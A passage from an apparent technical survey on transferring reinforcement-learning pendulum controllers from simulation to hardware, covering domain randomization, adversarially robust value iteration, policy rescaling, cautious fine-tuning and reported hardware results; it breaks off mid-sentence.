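In the earlier example of the simplified pendulum under PD control, a gain 5 per cent above the minimum earned the same reward on the nominal model as a gain 100 per cent above it. If the motor's strength instead varies uniformly by up to 20 per cent either way, the pendulum falls in about 38 per cent of attempts with the lower gain and in none with the higher gain, so training now favours the higher gain.

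Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand, as a percentage of the nominal values. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) describes an error of up to 15 per cent as a common assumption. But a single percentage rarely reflects how accurately the engineer knows each value, since lengths are much easier to measure than friction. It makes more sense to base each parameter's range on the uncertainty of its measurement.

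Some methods choose the ranges automatically. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one that starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy succeeds, and others that estimate the ranges from recorded hardware motion. Widening the ranges until the policy starts to fail shows how much variation it can learn to handle, which may be more or less than the real machine requires.

Randomisation ranges that are too wide can make a policy cautious. In an invented example, a fast policy scores 100 on machines close to the nominal model and 20 on very different ones, while a cautious policy scores 80 on all of them. If one draw in ten is very different, the fast policy averages 92 and training favours it. If half the draws are very different, its average falls to 60 and training favours the cautious policy, which scores 20 points lower than the fast one on a real machine close to the nominal model.

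Varying both motor strength and delay in simulation can place conflicting demands on the pendulum controller's gain. If the motor's strength ranges from half to one and a half times its nominal value, a gain high enough for the weakest motor is at least three times the minimum for the strongest. Delay limits how high the gain can go, so there may be no fixed gain that works across the whole range, in which case the trained controller will fail in some part of it.

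### Tuning the ranges from hardware results

Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, let the physical machine decide which distribution is best. Their method looks for

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi\ J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*_\phi)$$

Testing a single φ means training a policy from scratch and running it on the hardware, so the method has to manage with few tests. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. The model is a Gaussian process. For every φ it gives a predicted return and an uncertainty. The procedure is as follows:

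1. Pick several values of φ at random and train a policy for each. The Gaussian process needs about 5 to 10 results before its predictions are useful.
2. Run each policy several times on the machine, average the returns and fit the Gaussian process to them.
3. Find the φ with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. Train a policy with it, run the policy on the machine and add the result.
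4. Repeat until the return passes a chosen threshold or the budget runs out, then train a final policy with the φ that the model rates highest.

With ten initial candidates, ten more chosen using the model and five hardware runs for each, this would take 100 hardware runs and 21 training runs. At 6 seconds per hardware run, the length that Muratore and colleagues used on their Furuta pendulum, the machine would move for only 10 minutes, and computation would take most of the total time.

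On the Furuta pendulum, φ consisted of a mean and a variance for the mass and length of both the pendulum and the arm, eight numbers in all. The means could differ from the nominal values by up to 20 per cent, and the standard deviations could range from 0.1 to 10 per cent of those values. PPO trained each policy. In a preliminary test, a second simulator with known parameters replaced the hardware, and the search converged on the true values.

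The method does not fit the simulator to the machine's recorded motion. Muratore and colleagues see this as an advantage, because methods that combine system identification with training can get stuck. A poor policy may not move the machine enough to reveal its parameters, and the poor parameter estimates then produce another poor policy. Because the method skips this fitting, the best φ also need not be physically correct. If the real arm has friction that the simulator lacks, for example, training with a heavier arm might produce a policy that pushes harder and so works better. But none of the eight numbers could reproduce the effect of a control delay.

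### Training against the worst case

A policy that fails for 2 per cent of the sampled parameters loses little of its average reward, so domain randomization may never correct the failure. Adversarial training maximises reward under the worst disturbance instead. Part of the training program, called the adversary, chooses disturbances that lower the reward as much as possible within set limits:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{d\in\Omega}\ \int_0^\infty e^{-\eta t}\, r(x,u)\,dt$$

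Here x is the state, u the motor command, r the reward per unit of time and d the disturbance. Ω is the set of allowed disturbances, and η makes later rewards count for less.

In some versions the adversary is a second neural network that learns alongside the policy. Lutter and colleagues' robust fitted value iteration instead calculates both the best command and the worst disturbance from a formula. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) explains the derivation at greater length.

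The formula depends on two assumptions:

$$\dot x = a(x) + B(x)\,u, \qquad r(x,u) = q(x) - g(u)$$

The first equation requires the machine's accelerations to change in proportion to the command. This holds for the Furuta pendulum's usual equations, in which torque changes in proportion to voltage at a given speed. The second equation splits the reward into a score q for the state and a penalty g for motor effort. The penalty must be strictly convex, so each additional volt adds more to it than the last.

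### Deriving the command and the disturbance

Let V(x) be the value of state x, the total discounted reward available from there under the best policy and the worst disturbances. Start with an adversary that adds d directly to the state's rate of change. Over a short time Δt, the machine collects rΔt and moves to a state with a slightly different value, so

$$V(x) = \max_u \min_d \left[\,r\,\Delta t + (1-\eta\Delta t)\left(V(x) + \nabla V^{T}\dot x\,\Delta t\right)\right]$$

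where ∇V, the gradient, points in the direction in which the value rises fastest. Subtracting V from both sides, dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink to zero gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

$$\eta V = \max_u \min_d \left[\,q - g(u) + \nabla V^{T}(a + Bu + d)\right]$$

Only two terms contain the command, ∇VᵀBu and −g(u). Their sum is largest where its derivative is zero, which requires ∇g(u) = Bᵀ∇V. Because g is strictly convex, this has a single solution:

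$$u^* = (\nabla g)^{-1}\left(B^{T}\nabla V\right)$$

The quantity Bᵀ∇V measures how quickly an extra volt raises the value. The cost g determines how strongly the motor responds to it. A quadratic cost gives a command proportional to Bᵀ∇V, while no cost at all gives full voltage in one direction or the other. Lutter and colleagues chose a cost that rises without limit as the command approaches the motor's maximum, which gives

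$$u^* = \frac{2u_{\max}}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{B^{T}\nabla V}{\beta}\right)$$

with β = 0.1 on the Furuta pendulum. A smaller β makes the policy reach full voltage sooner.

Only one term contains the disturbance, ∇Vᵀd. If the adversary can choose any d up to size D, this term is smallest when d points directly against the gradient:

$$d^* = -D\,\frac{\nabla V}{\lVert\nabla V\rVert}$$

Substituting d* into the equation adds a penalty of −D‖∇V‖. The penalty is large where a small push would greatly reduce future reward, such as when the pendulum is about to fall too far for the controller to recover it. The best policy therefore avoids such states if it can.

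The same reasoning applies to the other errors. Each disturbance enters the equations in a different place, so its effect on the value, written z below, has a different formula.

| Error | Equation with the disturbance | Effect on value, z | Worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: missing physics | $\dot x = a + Bu + d$ | $\nabla V$ | $-D\,z/\lVert z\rVert$ |
| Action: imperfect motor | $\dot x = a + B(u+d)$ | $B^{T}\nabla V$ | $-D\,z/\lVert z\rVert$ |
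| Observation: imperfect sensors | $\dot x = a(x+d) + B(x+d)u$ | $\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial B}{\partial x}u\right)^{T}\nabla V$ | $-D\,z/\lVert z\rVert$ |
| Parameters: wrong masses or lengths | $\dot x = a(p+d) + B(p+d)u$ | $\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial B}{\partial p}u\right)^{T}\nabla V$ | $c - h\,\mathrm{sign}(z)$ |

With a single motor, the worst action disturbance is a fixed voltage D opposing the command. To model observation error, the simulator calculates the motion from a state slightly different from the one the policy receives.

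The worst value of each parameter is always at one end of its range, but which end depends on the state, so the adversary can make the pendulum heavy in one part of the swing and light in the next. A real pendulum's mass doesn't change as it swings, so the training is more pessimistic than a constant error in mass would require.

The formulas for observation and parameter errors are approximate because they treat the effect of d as proportional to its size and ignore how d changes B when choosing the command. As a result, neither the policy nor the adversary can respond to the other's current choice.

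Robust fitted value iteration represents V with a neural network. It samples states from the whole range of angles and speeds and simulates a short trajectory from each, using the formulas for the command and all four disturbances. The rewards along the trajectory plus the value of the final state give a new estimate of the starting state's value. The program fits the network to these estimates and repeats until V converges.

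### How strong the adversary should be

The set of allowed disturbances determines what the policy learns to tolerate. A very small set produces almost the same policy as training on the nominal model. If the set is too large, no policy can succeed. For example, an adversary that can add or subtract the motor's full voltage can cancel every command. Lutter and colleagues let parameters vary by up to 15 per cent and limited the overall size of the other disturbances. They also varied the strength of those disturbances randomly over time so that the policy would not overfit to the worst case.

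A single adversary acting on the state could in principle reproduce all four kinds of error, but its allowed set would have to be large and would include many motions that no real error could cause. Keeping the four adversaries separate makes the policy less cautious.

An adversary can also prevent a controller from learning, even when a good policy exists. Lutter and colleagues tested a version of their method that trained only on states the current policy had recently visited. When the adversary could use its full allowed set, this version never learned to swing up either the Furuta pendulum or the cart-pole. It began to fail when the adversary's limits exceeded 10 per cent of the full set on the Furuta pendulum and 30 per cent on the cart-pole. The version that sampled the whole state space learned both tasks against the full set, with only a slight loss of performance.

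The version that learned from the states it visited did worse because the adversary kept it from balancing the pendulum, so it never recorded the high rewards near upright. Sampling the whole state space includes upright states from the start, and the program can then learn the value of the states that lead to them. An engineer using a standard algorithm such as PPO, which also learns from visited states, might avoid this problem by starting with a weak adversary and strengthening it gradually. Lutter and colleagues attribute the Furuta pendulum's lower limit to its light parts, which accelerate sharply in response to small changes in the command.

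### Starting states and memory

A policy can fail on hardware because a small model error takes the pendulum into states it never met in training. Starting attempts from many different positions reduces this risk. Lutter and colleagues trained PPO with the pendulum starting either near its hanging position or at any angle, and with or without domain randomization. On the physical Furuta pendulum, always starting from hanging, the four versions succeeded as follows:

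| Starting angle in training | Fixed parameters | Randomized parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Near hanging | 33% | 47% |
| Anywhere | 60% | 100% |

All four had succeeded in every simulated attempt. Randomization did little for PPO with the narrow starting range, and the average reward on hardware was lower with it than without it. It helped much more when training also covered all angles. SAC depended less on either choice, with at least 87 per cent success in all four versions, perhaps because its bonus for varied actions already takes it through more states.

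Memory can also help a policy handle differences between machines. Parameters usually stay constant during an attempt, so recent commands and the resulting motion contain information about them. For example, if the arm accelerates less than expected after a 2-volt command, the motor is probably weak or the friction high. A policy with a short history can adjust to this, while one that receives only the current angles and speeds has to use the same compromise for every machine. Böhm and colleagues found that a DQN learned to swing up their pendulum only when it had a memory of earlier readings, which suggests that memory can matter in practice when delays vary.

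Training can also use privileged information, which is available in the simulator but cannot be measured by a real machine's sensors. Aljalbout and colleagues describe two common forms. In an asymmetric actor-critic, only the network that estimates future reward during training receives the true parameters. The policy learns from ordinary measurements, so it can run on the hardware unchanged. In rapid motor adaptation, the policy is trained with a compressed description of the parameters, and another network learns to estimate that description from recent motion. On the machine, the policy uses the estimate instead.

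Like system identification, these methods need motion that reveals how the machine behaves. Swing-up provides plenty of it but balancing provides little, so a change in the motor after the pendulum has settled may be hard to detect until the tilt grows.

### A comparison on the Furuta pendulum

Menzenbach's 2019 bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Benchmarking Sim-2-Real Algorithms on Real-World Platforms*, compared two transfer methods on Furuta swing-up. Active domain randomization trains additional networks to propose simulator parameters. These networks earn a reward when a classifier can distinguish the resulting motion from motion on the nominal model, so training concentrates on parameters that visibly change the policy's behaviour. Adversarially robust policy learning disturbs the simulator at random moments in the direction that most increases the policy's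 command, on the reasoning that larger commands tend to destabilise the machine.

Menzenbach also tested PPO alone and PPO with ordinary domain randomization, which varied nine parameters with a spread of a fifth of their nominal values. All four methods used PPO to update the policy. A run counted as successful if the pendulum was upright and almost still, with the arm near its target, throughout the last second.

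| Training method | Successful hardware runs | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain randomization | 100% | 2,524 |
| Active domain randomization | 83% | 2,221 |
| PPO alone | 0% | 332 |
| Adversarially robust policy learning | 0% | 2 |

Every policy succeeded in every attempt on the nominal model, but the PPO policy was fragile when Menzenbach altered the simulation's parameters. At normal gravity, it worked with the nominal motor resistance of 8.4 ohms but failed at 7.2 ohms, a reduction that makes the motor about 17 per cent stronger at a given voltage and speed. Policies trained with either kind of domain randomization worked at every resistance tested, from 6 to 9 ohms.

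The adversarial policies applied very high voltages on the hardware and failed immediately. This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because Menzenbach suggests that the disturbances may have been too strong and the method may need more tuning. The policies also received the simulator's parameters as inputs. The true values are unknown on hardware, so Menzenbach supplied the nominal ones. Doing the same in simulation made little difference, which suggests that the policies hardly used these inputs and that the substitution did not cause the failure.

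None of the four methods varied delay in training, and in simulation every policy failed at the smallest added delay that Menzenbach tried. A policy can thus tolerate large changes in motor resistance but almost no added delay.

Menzenbach names active domain randomization the best method overall, partly because it did better in the randomized simulations and needs less tuning of the ranges. On the physical pendulum, though, ordinary randomization did better. The comparison cannot settle which is better in general, because Menzenbach selected the best policies from each method, tried others if those failed on the machine, and does not give the number of hardware runs. The gap between 83 and 100 per cent could come from a single failure in six. The gap between either kind of randomization and PPO alone is much more convincing.

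### Rescaling a policy

An engineer who knows how the real machine differs from the simulated one may be able to correct the policy without retraining it. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) uses dimensional analysis to do this. Buckingham's theorem states that any physical law can be written using only dimensionless ratios, such as one length divided by another. Two machines with the same ratios move in the same way apart from scale.

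Their example is a simple pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Let π₀ be a policy trained for mass m₀, length l₀ and gravity g₀. On a pendulum with m₁, l₁ and g₁, the torque should be

$$\tau = \frac{m_1 l_1 g_1}{m_0 l_0 g_0}\;\pi_0\!\left(\alpha,\ \dot\alpha\sqrt{\frac{l_1 g_0}{l_0 g_1}}\right)$$

For a pendulum of the same mass but twice the length, the controller multiplies the measured speed by 1.41 before passing it to the policy, because longer pendulums move more slowly. It then doubles the torque the policy returns.

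The rescaled policy performs exactly as well as the original only if the remaining ratios match. For the simple pendulum, these include the maximum torque divided by mgl, the duration of the attempt divided by √(l/g), and the scaled reward weights. Pascoa and colleagues trained a policy with SAC for 30,000 simulated steps and ran it on a real pendulum with masses from 0.74 to 1.73 kg, lengths from 31 to 44 cm and three torque limits. The rescaled policy earned higher rewards over a wider range of these settings than the unchanged policy.

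They did not test a Furuta pendulum, which has more ratios to match, including arm length to pendulum length, one mass to the other, friction and motor drag. The ratio of the delay to √(l/g) must also match. If every part of a machine shrank to half its length, the delay would have to fall by 29 per cent to keep that ratio the same. A smaller machine with the same electronics is therefore harder to control, and rescaling the policy cannot make up for that. The method is most useful for known changes in overall size or weight.

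### Cautious fine-tuning on hardware

A policy that already balances the real pendulum can often improve with a little practice on it. But a search for better settings could try bad ones and damage the machine. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske (2020) reduce this risk in *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* by searching only near policies they have already tested.

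Like Muratore and colleagues, they fit a Gaussian process to hardware returns, but its inputs are weights of the policy network rather than simulator ranges. Let w be these weights, σ(w) the model's uncertainty about their return and σ_f its uncertainty far from any data. The search may only try weights that satisfy

$$\sigma(w) \le c\,\sigma_f$$

Setting c = 1 removes the restriction, and a smaller c keeps the search closer to earlier tests. The permitted region grows as results come in. Among the permitted weights, the method picks those with the highest predicted return plus twice the uncertainty, which balances expected performance against the chance to learn.

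The restriction also gives an estimate of the worst outcome. If every permitted policy lies within a distance r of one that the machine has already run, and the return changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

$$J(w_{\text{new}}) \ge J(w_{\text{nearest}}) - rL$$

The true L is unknown, so Fröhlich and colleagues suggest inferring it from the data. If the value is too low, the estimate will be too optimistic. This is a concern for a pendulum because its return can drop suddenly. Small changes in the weights may have no effect until one makes the pendulum fall, which ends the attempt and loses all later reward.

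The method was tested on a Quanser Furuta pendulum, where it had to move the arm back and forth along a smooth curve while keeping the pendulum upright. A network first learned in simulation to imitate a stabilising controller from 30 seconds of its motion. On the hardware, the method adjusted only the network's last layer. Each attempt lasted at most 20 seconds, so 100 attempts took about half an hour of running time.

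Over ten repetitions, cautious optimisation reached much better final performance than CMA-ES, a standard method that tries random variations and moves toward the best ones. Cautious optimisation also performed better on average during the search, which matters for wear and safety. When Fröhlich and colleagues let CMA-ES make large changes, the pendulum often became unstable and came close to damaging the machine, so they used a more moderate setting for the comparison. They left out a third method, TuRBO, because it behaved unpredictably early on.

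The experiment did not include swing-up. It also started from a policy that could already balance, so it does not show that the method can fix a policy that falls immediately.

### What each method costs and misses

| Method | Hardware data | Computation | Performance on the nominal model | Errors it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization with fixed ranges | Only measurements to set the ranges | One training run, usually longer | Tends to fall as the ranges widen | Values outside the ranges and effects missing from the simulator |
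| Ranges tuned by Bayesian optimisation | Several runs per candidate | A full training run per candidate | May fall, because only hardware returns count | Effects that the tuned parameters cannot imitate |
| Robust fitted value iteration | None, but it needs approximate equations | One run, slower than without the adversary | Falls as the allowed set grows | Delay and disturbances beyond the allowed set |
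| Wide starting states | None | More practice | Usually little change | Model errors that no practised state reveals |
| Memory or inferred parameters | None | A larger network, sometimes trained in stages | Little loss if recent motion is informative | Variations absent from training |
| Rescaling | Measurements of the new machine | Almost none | No loss if all ratios match | Any ratio that differs |
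| Cautious fine-tuning | About 100 attempts | Little | May fall, because it tunes for one real machine | Later wear and tasks outside the tuning runs |

The loss of nominal performance varies. In Lutter and colleagues' simulated Furuta pendulum, where zero is a perfect score, the adversary lowered the average reward from −28 to −41. Domain randomization lowered PPO's average from −38 to −49 but left SAC's at −28. An engineer can measure this loss before running the controller on hardware, and a large loss is a reason to check whether some ranges are wider than necessary.

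Errors left out of training are harder to notice because they have no effect in the simulator. On the physical cart-pole, where Lutter and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to backlash and stiction, randomizing other parameters did not help SAC. Its success rate was 53 per cent without randomization and 40 per cent with it. The robust policy tolerated changes in the Furuta pendulum's mass but chattered while balancing, because it made strong corrections and had been trained without a small delay present in the hardware. Training for one kind of error can therefore make a policy more sensitive to another. It is safest to add the measured delay to the simulator before adding an adversary or widening any parameter ranges, and to vary the delay along with the other parameters.

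## How much performance is lost on the physical pendulum

In 2021 Lutter and colleagues compared 15 training variants on two physical machines, a Quanser Furuta pendulum and a Quanser cart-pole. They trained every policy in simulation, using rigid-body equations and the manufacturer's parameter values, then ran it on the machines without further training. Each run started with the pendulum hanging down.

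Three variants used fitted value iteration: the robust version from the previous section, a plain version without the adversary, and a plain version that learned only from states its current policy had visited. The other 12 came from SAC, DDPG and PPO, each with narrow or wide starting angles and fixed or randomized parameters.

In simulation, all 15 variants succeeded in every run on the Furuta pendulum, and the lowest success rate on the cart-pole was 98 per cent. The table gives selected results for the Furuta pendulum. The reward penalizes distance from the upright target and motor effort, so zero is a perfect score.

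| Training | Starting angles | Parameters | Success on hardware | Reward in simulation | Reward on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Wide | Randomized | 100% | −49 | −81 |
| Plain value iteration | All states | Fixed | 100% | −28 | −82 |
| SAC | Wide | Randomized | 100% | −28 | −92 |
| Robust value iteration | All states | Adversarial | 100% | −41 | −278 |
| SAC | Wide | Fixed | 100% | −28 | −351 |
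| DDPG | Narrow | Fixed | 47% | −31 | −614 |
| PPO | Narrow | Fixed | 33% | −81 | −719 |
| PPO | Wide | Fixed | 60% | −38 | −755 |
| Plain value iteration | Visited states | Fixed | 0% | −40 | −1,010 |

Much of the performance loss doesn't show up in the success rate. SAC with wide starting angles and fixed parameters succeeded in every hardware run, but its total penalty was about 12 times larger than in simulation, so it must have taken longer to settle, strayed further from upright or used more voltage.

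The variant in the last row failed in every run on the Furuta pendulum, with almost the same reward each time, but succeeded in every run on the physical cart-pole. Good transfer to one small pendulum is therefore weak evidence of good transfer to another.

All the hardware success rates are multiples of 1/15, which suggests 15 runs per variant. A difference of one or two successes between variants could easily be due to chance.

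### An error in the published table

In the published table, the column for fixed or randomized parameters contradicts the row names in nine of the 12 rows for SAC, DDPG and PPO. According to the row names, "PPO & UDR" uses uniform domain randomization (UDR) and "PPO" does not. The column swaps the fixed and randomized labels for narrow starting angles, and marks both versions as randomized for wide ones.

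The row names are almost certainly right. If the column were correct, the table would list two identical PPO setups with wide starting angles, one with 60 per cent success and the other with 100. The paper's text also agrees with the row names. With narrow starting angles, randomization raised the success of all three algorithms on the Furuta pendulum, but a reader who trusted the column would conclude the opposite.

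In a longer paper published later in 2021, Lutter and colleagues reprinted the table with the same column. They also wrote that, among the SAC, DDPG and PPO policies, only those with wide starting angles transferred successfully. But in their table, SAC with narrow starting angles and randomized parameters succeeded in every run on both machines, although its cart-pole reward was poor, at −395.

### Why randomization helped one machine more

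The next table compares success rates on the two physical machines, using the row names to identify the randomized versions.

| Algorithm and starting angles | Furuta, fixed | Furuta, randomized | Cart-pole, fixed | Cart-pole, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, narrow | 87% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SAC, wide | 100% | 100% | 53% | 40% |
| DDPG, narrow | 47% | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| DDPG, wide | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
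| PPO, narrow | 33% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, wide | 60% | 100% | 0% | 40% |

On the Furuta pendulum, randomization raised the success rate wherever there was room for improvement. Lutter and colleagues attribute this to the machine's construction. Its pendulum weighs only 24 grams and a strong motor drives the arm directly, so small errors in the kinds of values that randomization varies, such as masses and lengths, cause large errors in acceleration.

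The cart-pole has a heavier pendulum, at 127 grams, and is less sensitive to such errors. Its main problems are stiction and backlash in the geared drive. The training did not vary either of these, and changing the simulated masses does not prepare a policy for them.

Randomization did not clearly harm the cart-pole policies either. If there were 15 runs per variant, the three apparent losses were of two, one and one runs, while the two gains were much larger, at 15 runs for SAC and six for PPO. A likely reason for SAC's gain is that varying the parameters also exposes the policy to more states during training. Lutter and colleagues show that SAC, trained on a simpler simulated pendulum with narrow starting angles and fixed parameters, learned a policy that worked only along its usual path. Randomization can therefore help even when the simulator's real error is not among the parameters it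 varies, but adding stiction and backlash to the simulator is a more direct remedy.

### Changing the pendulum's weight

Lutter and colleagues also attached small weights to the physical pendulums. They tested the two versions of value iteration that train on all states and the best of the other policies. To imitate a lighter pendulum, they attached a weight on the opposite side of the pivot, where it cancels part of gravity's torque.

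This counterweight only approximates a lighter pendulum, which would fall at the same rate as the original if it had the same shape. The counterweight reduces the gravitational torque and increases the moment of inertia, so the pendulum falls more slowly and is, in one respect, easier to balance.

On the Furuta pendulum, the robust policy followed almost the same path with every added weight. With 3 grams or more added, the plain version failed several swing-ups before it could balance the pendulum. The SAC, DDPG and PPO policies with randomization also got worse, and in some runs the pendulum moved through almost the whole range of angles and speeds.

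Three grams is 12.5 per cent of the pendulum's mass, but at the tip of a uniform rod it would increase the gravitational torque by 25 per cent and the moment of inertia by 37.5 per cent. The test is therefore harder than a 12.5 per cent change in the simulator's mass parameter might suggest.

On the cart-pole, the robust policy still swung the heavier pendulums up but failed slightly more often to balance them, which Lutter and colleagues attribute to backlash. The experiment supports the claim that adversarial training made the policy tolerate changes in mass, but it does not measure the robustness gap, because the robust policy never reached its limit on the Furuta pendulum.

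### The cost of strong corrections

On the unmodified Furuta pendulum, the robust policy scored −278 and its plain version −82, although both succeeded in every run. The sim-to-real gap, which is the simulated reward minus the hardware score, was 237 for the robust policy and 54 for the plain one. The robust policy's low score came from chatter while balancing. Balancing accounted for about 90 per cent of its motor cost, compared with 10 per cent for the plain policy.

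Adversarial training taught the robust policy to apply nearly full voltage as soon as the pendulum leaves its intended path. This behaviour lets the policy tolerate a heavier pendulum, but it also causes the chatter on hardware, where there are always small deviations. In simulation the pendulum seldom leaves its path, and the robust policy's motor cost was slightly lower than the plain policy's.

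A small delay turns strong corrections into oscillation. When the pendulum passes upright, the old command keeps acting briefly and pushes it too far. The policy responds with a strong command in the other direction, which also lasts too long. The pendulum has very little friction to damp this motion.

On the cart-pole, by contrast, strong corrections improved performance. The robust policy scored −74 and succeeded in every run, while the plain policy scored −144 and succeeded in 73 per cent. The plain policy's commands were too small to overcome stiction until the pole leaned noticeably, so the cart swung back and forth around the centre of the track. The robust policy's larger commands moved the cart immediately and kept it centred.

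The robust policy also did better on the Furuta pendulum than both the plain version and the best PPO policy when only swing-up is counted. It might therefore make sense to use the robust policy for swing-up and a gentler controller for balancing, but Lutter and colleagues did not test this combination.

### When rapid commands break the machine

Xu and Tran (2026) encountered a more destructive form of the problem in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*. They used TD3 to train a swing-up policy for the laboratory cart-pole on which they had earlier tested balancing. The policy worked in simulation with fixed parameters and no noise. In a hardware test that lasted about two seconds, the voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 20 ms, the cart slipped as it reversed, and a plastic wheel broke.

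When Xu and Tran added moderate noise to the simulator's states and commands, the simulated policy also began to switch violently. Simulating with noise could therefore have revealed the problem before the first hardware run.

They then put a low-pass filter between the policy and the motor:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \frac{h}{\tau}(x_t - y_t)$$

Here x is the policy's command, y the filtered command, h the 10 ms time step and τ a constant of 0.3 seconds. The filtered command moves one thirtieth of the way toward the policy's command at each step, so with a range of −10 to 10 volts it can change by at most 0.67 volts per step. The filter was active in both training and the hardware tests, so the policy could learn to work with the slower response.

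Xu and Tran also trained policies with different sets of randomized parameters and tried them all on the machine. The only one that worked was trained with the rotor's inertia and two motor constants varying by up to 5 per cent. Policies trained with four parameters or all parameters varying by up to 10 per cent failed, as did those trained with fixed parameters.

In noise-free simulation, several of the failed policies had slightly higher rewards than the successful one. But in the strongest noise test, the successful policy brought the pole near upright in all 100 simulated runs, while none of the others did so in more than 88.

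Even the successful policy was much slower on the physical pendulum. In simulation, it brought the pole near upright in about two seconds, but on the machine the whole process, including the handover to the balancing policy, typically took 15 to 40 seconds. Settling after the handover probably explains only part of this difference.

The experiment does not show that varying three parameters is better than varying four. The ranges and training schedules also changed, and Xu and Tran did not train a version of the successful policy without randomization for comparison. The experiment's clearest lesson is that engineers need to limit rapid command changes before running a new swing-up policy on a machine it could damage.

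### REINFORCE against PD control

Motor effort can also increase on hardware without visibly affecting the pendulum. In *Application of the REINFORCE Algorithm in Real-Time Inverted Pendulum Control*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Paldanius (2026) compared a small neural network with a hand-tuned PD controller on a Quanser Qube-Servo 2. The controllers only had to balance the pendulum, after an operator had lifted it close to upright.

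The network received two inputs, one combining the arm's angle and speed and the other combining the pendulum's. Training used REINFORCE and a reward of one point for every 2 ms that the pendulum stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the arm within 60 degrees of centre. After about 2,100 attempts, the policy balanced the pendulum for the full five seconds in all 20 evaluation runs.

Paldanius then tested it in Quanser's own simulator and on the physical machine. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) angle error and voltage from 10 to 60 seconds into a single run of each controller. On the physical machine, the angles are relative to the average position during the run.

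| Measure | Policy, Quanser simulator | PD, Quanser simulator | Policy, real machine | PD, real machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 0.22° | 0.18° | 0.11° | 0.18° |
| Voltage | 0.85 V | 0.19 V | 0.44 V | 0.17 V |
| Peak voltage | 6.27 V | 0.62 V | 1.34 V | 0.81 V |

On the real machine, the learned policy's smaller angle error is not meaningful, because one encoder step is about 0.18 degrees. The difference in voltage is clearer, as the policy used about 2.6 times as much as the PD controller.

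Paldanius attributes the extra voltage mainly to the reward, which does not penalize motor effort. But the same policy used almost no voltage once it had settled in the training simulator, so some effect missing from that simulator must also have kept triggering corrections. Encoder steps are a likely cause, because a change of one step makes the estimated speed jump.

The thesis shows that a simple learned policy can balance a real Furuta pendulum for a minute, but not how reliably. Paldanius reports that some other attempts failed soon after the controller took over or developed growing oscillations, but does not say how many. The policy used in the successful attempts came from one training run, and other settings did not always produce a working policy. There is little reason to prefer this policy to PD control for balancing alone, and Paldanius does not claim otherwise.

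### A rotary double pendulum

A controller for a more difficult machine can still transfer well if the engineer models the machine carefully. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for a Rotary Double-Inverted Pendulum* (Ju, Lee and Lee, 2025) used a rotating arm with two pendulums linked end to end. Each pendulum can point up or down, which gives four positions where the machine can rest or balance. A single policy had to reach all four, with the target position as an input.

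Ju and colleagues weighed and measured the parts, then estimated inertia and friction from recorded swings. They used computer models of the parts to set starting values and limits for the fit, which helps prevent physically impossible results. As a check, they moved the arm back and forth and compared the pendulums' motion with the simulation. The measured and simulated motions were close but not identical.

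The policy commands the arm's acceleration rather than the motor's voltage. The equations of motion therefore need no model of arm friction or back-EMF, as long as the motor controller can produce the requested acceleration. Commanding acceleration may have removed one of the main sources of error found on smaller pendulums. The drive also uses belts, which reduce backlash.

The policy was trained with truncated quantile critics (TQC), a relative of SAC that discards the most optimistic estimates of future reward. Every training episode began from random angles and speeds, so training included recovery from unusual states. The average reward in simulation reached 897 out of a possible 1,000.

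On hardware, the policy moved the pendulums through all four positions in about a minute and recovered from a disturbance in each. In a separate swing-up test, it also recovered from a push. After the same push, a controller following a precomputed path exceeded the arm's speed limit and triggered an automatic stop.

These recordings show that transfer is possible without domain randomization, even with two pendulums, but not how often it succeeds. Ju and colleagues report neither a hardware success rate nor the hardware reward, so there is no number to compare with 897. The comparison with the other controller is a demonstration, and measuring the difference in robustness would require repeated pushes of equal strength.

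### A pendulum on a moving board

Truong and colleagues reported a higher success figure on hardware than in simulation for the pendulum on the tilting board of their marble maze. They measured the motor's properties for the simulator and trained the pendulum policy with TQC, first on a stationary board and then with increasingly fast tilting. In the later stages they randomized friction, motor strength, pendulum inertia, sensor noise and delay.

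Each combination of board motion and delay had 500 simulated attempts. An attempt succeeded if it met limits on speed and cable twist and the pendulum was balanced near the end.

| Board motion | Success with 5 ms delay | Success with 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Both directions, up to 30° per second | 95.8% | 85.6% |
| Both directions, up to 45° per second | 92.0% | 81.6% |
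| Both directions, up to 60° per second | 85.8% | 71.8% |

The extra 5 ms of delay had little effect when the board was stationary but reduced performance by 10 to 14 percentage points when the board tilted in both directions. Testing only on a stationary board would therefore have missed most of the policy's sensitivity to delay.

On the physical machine, where the delay was about 5 ms, the pendulum was within 10 degrees of upright for 99.5 per cent of a 338-second recording while the board moved. Truong and colleagues attribute the high figure to milder conditions than in simulation. The real board tilted at up to 33 degrees per second, about half the fastest simulated limit, and did not always tilt in both directions at once.

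The two figures also measure different things, since the simulated one is the share of successful attempts and the hardware one is the share of time near upright. A pendulum that fell once and quickly swung back up would lose little time in a long recording. In this recording, 0.5 per cent is about 1.7 seconds.

The definition of upright differs too. The simulation used true vertical, but the hardware encoder measured the pendulum's angle relative to the board, which tilted by up to 7.7 degrees. A perfectly vertical pendulum could therefore appear to lean. This makes the following results harder to interpret:

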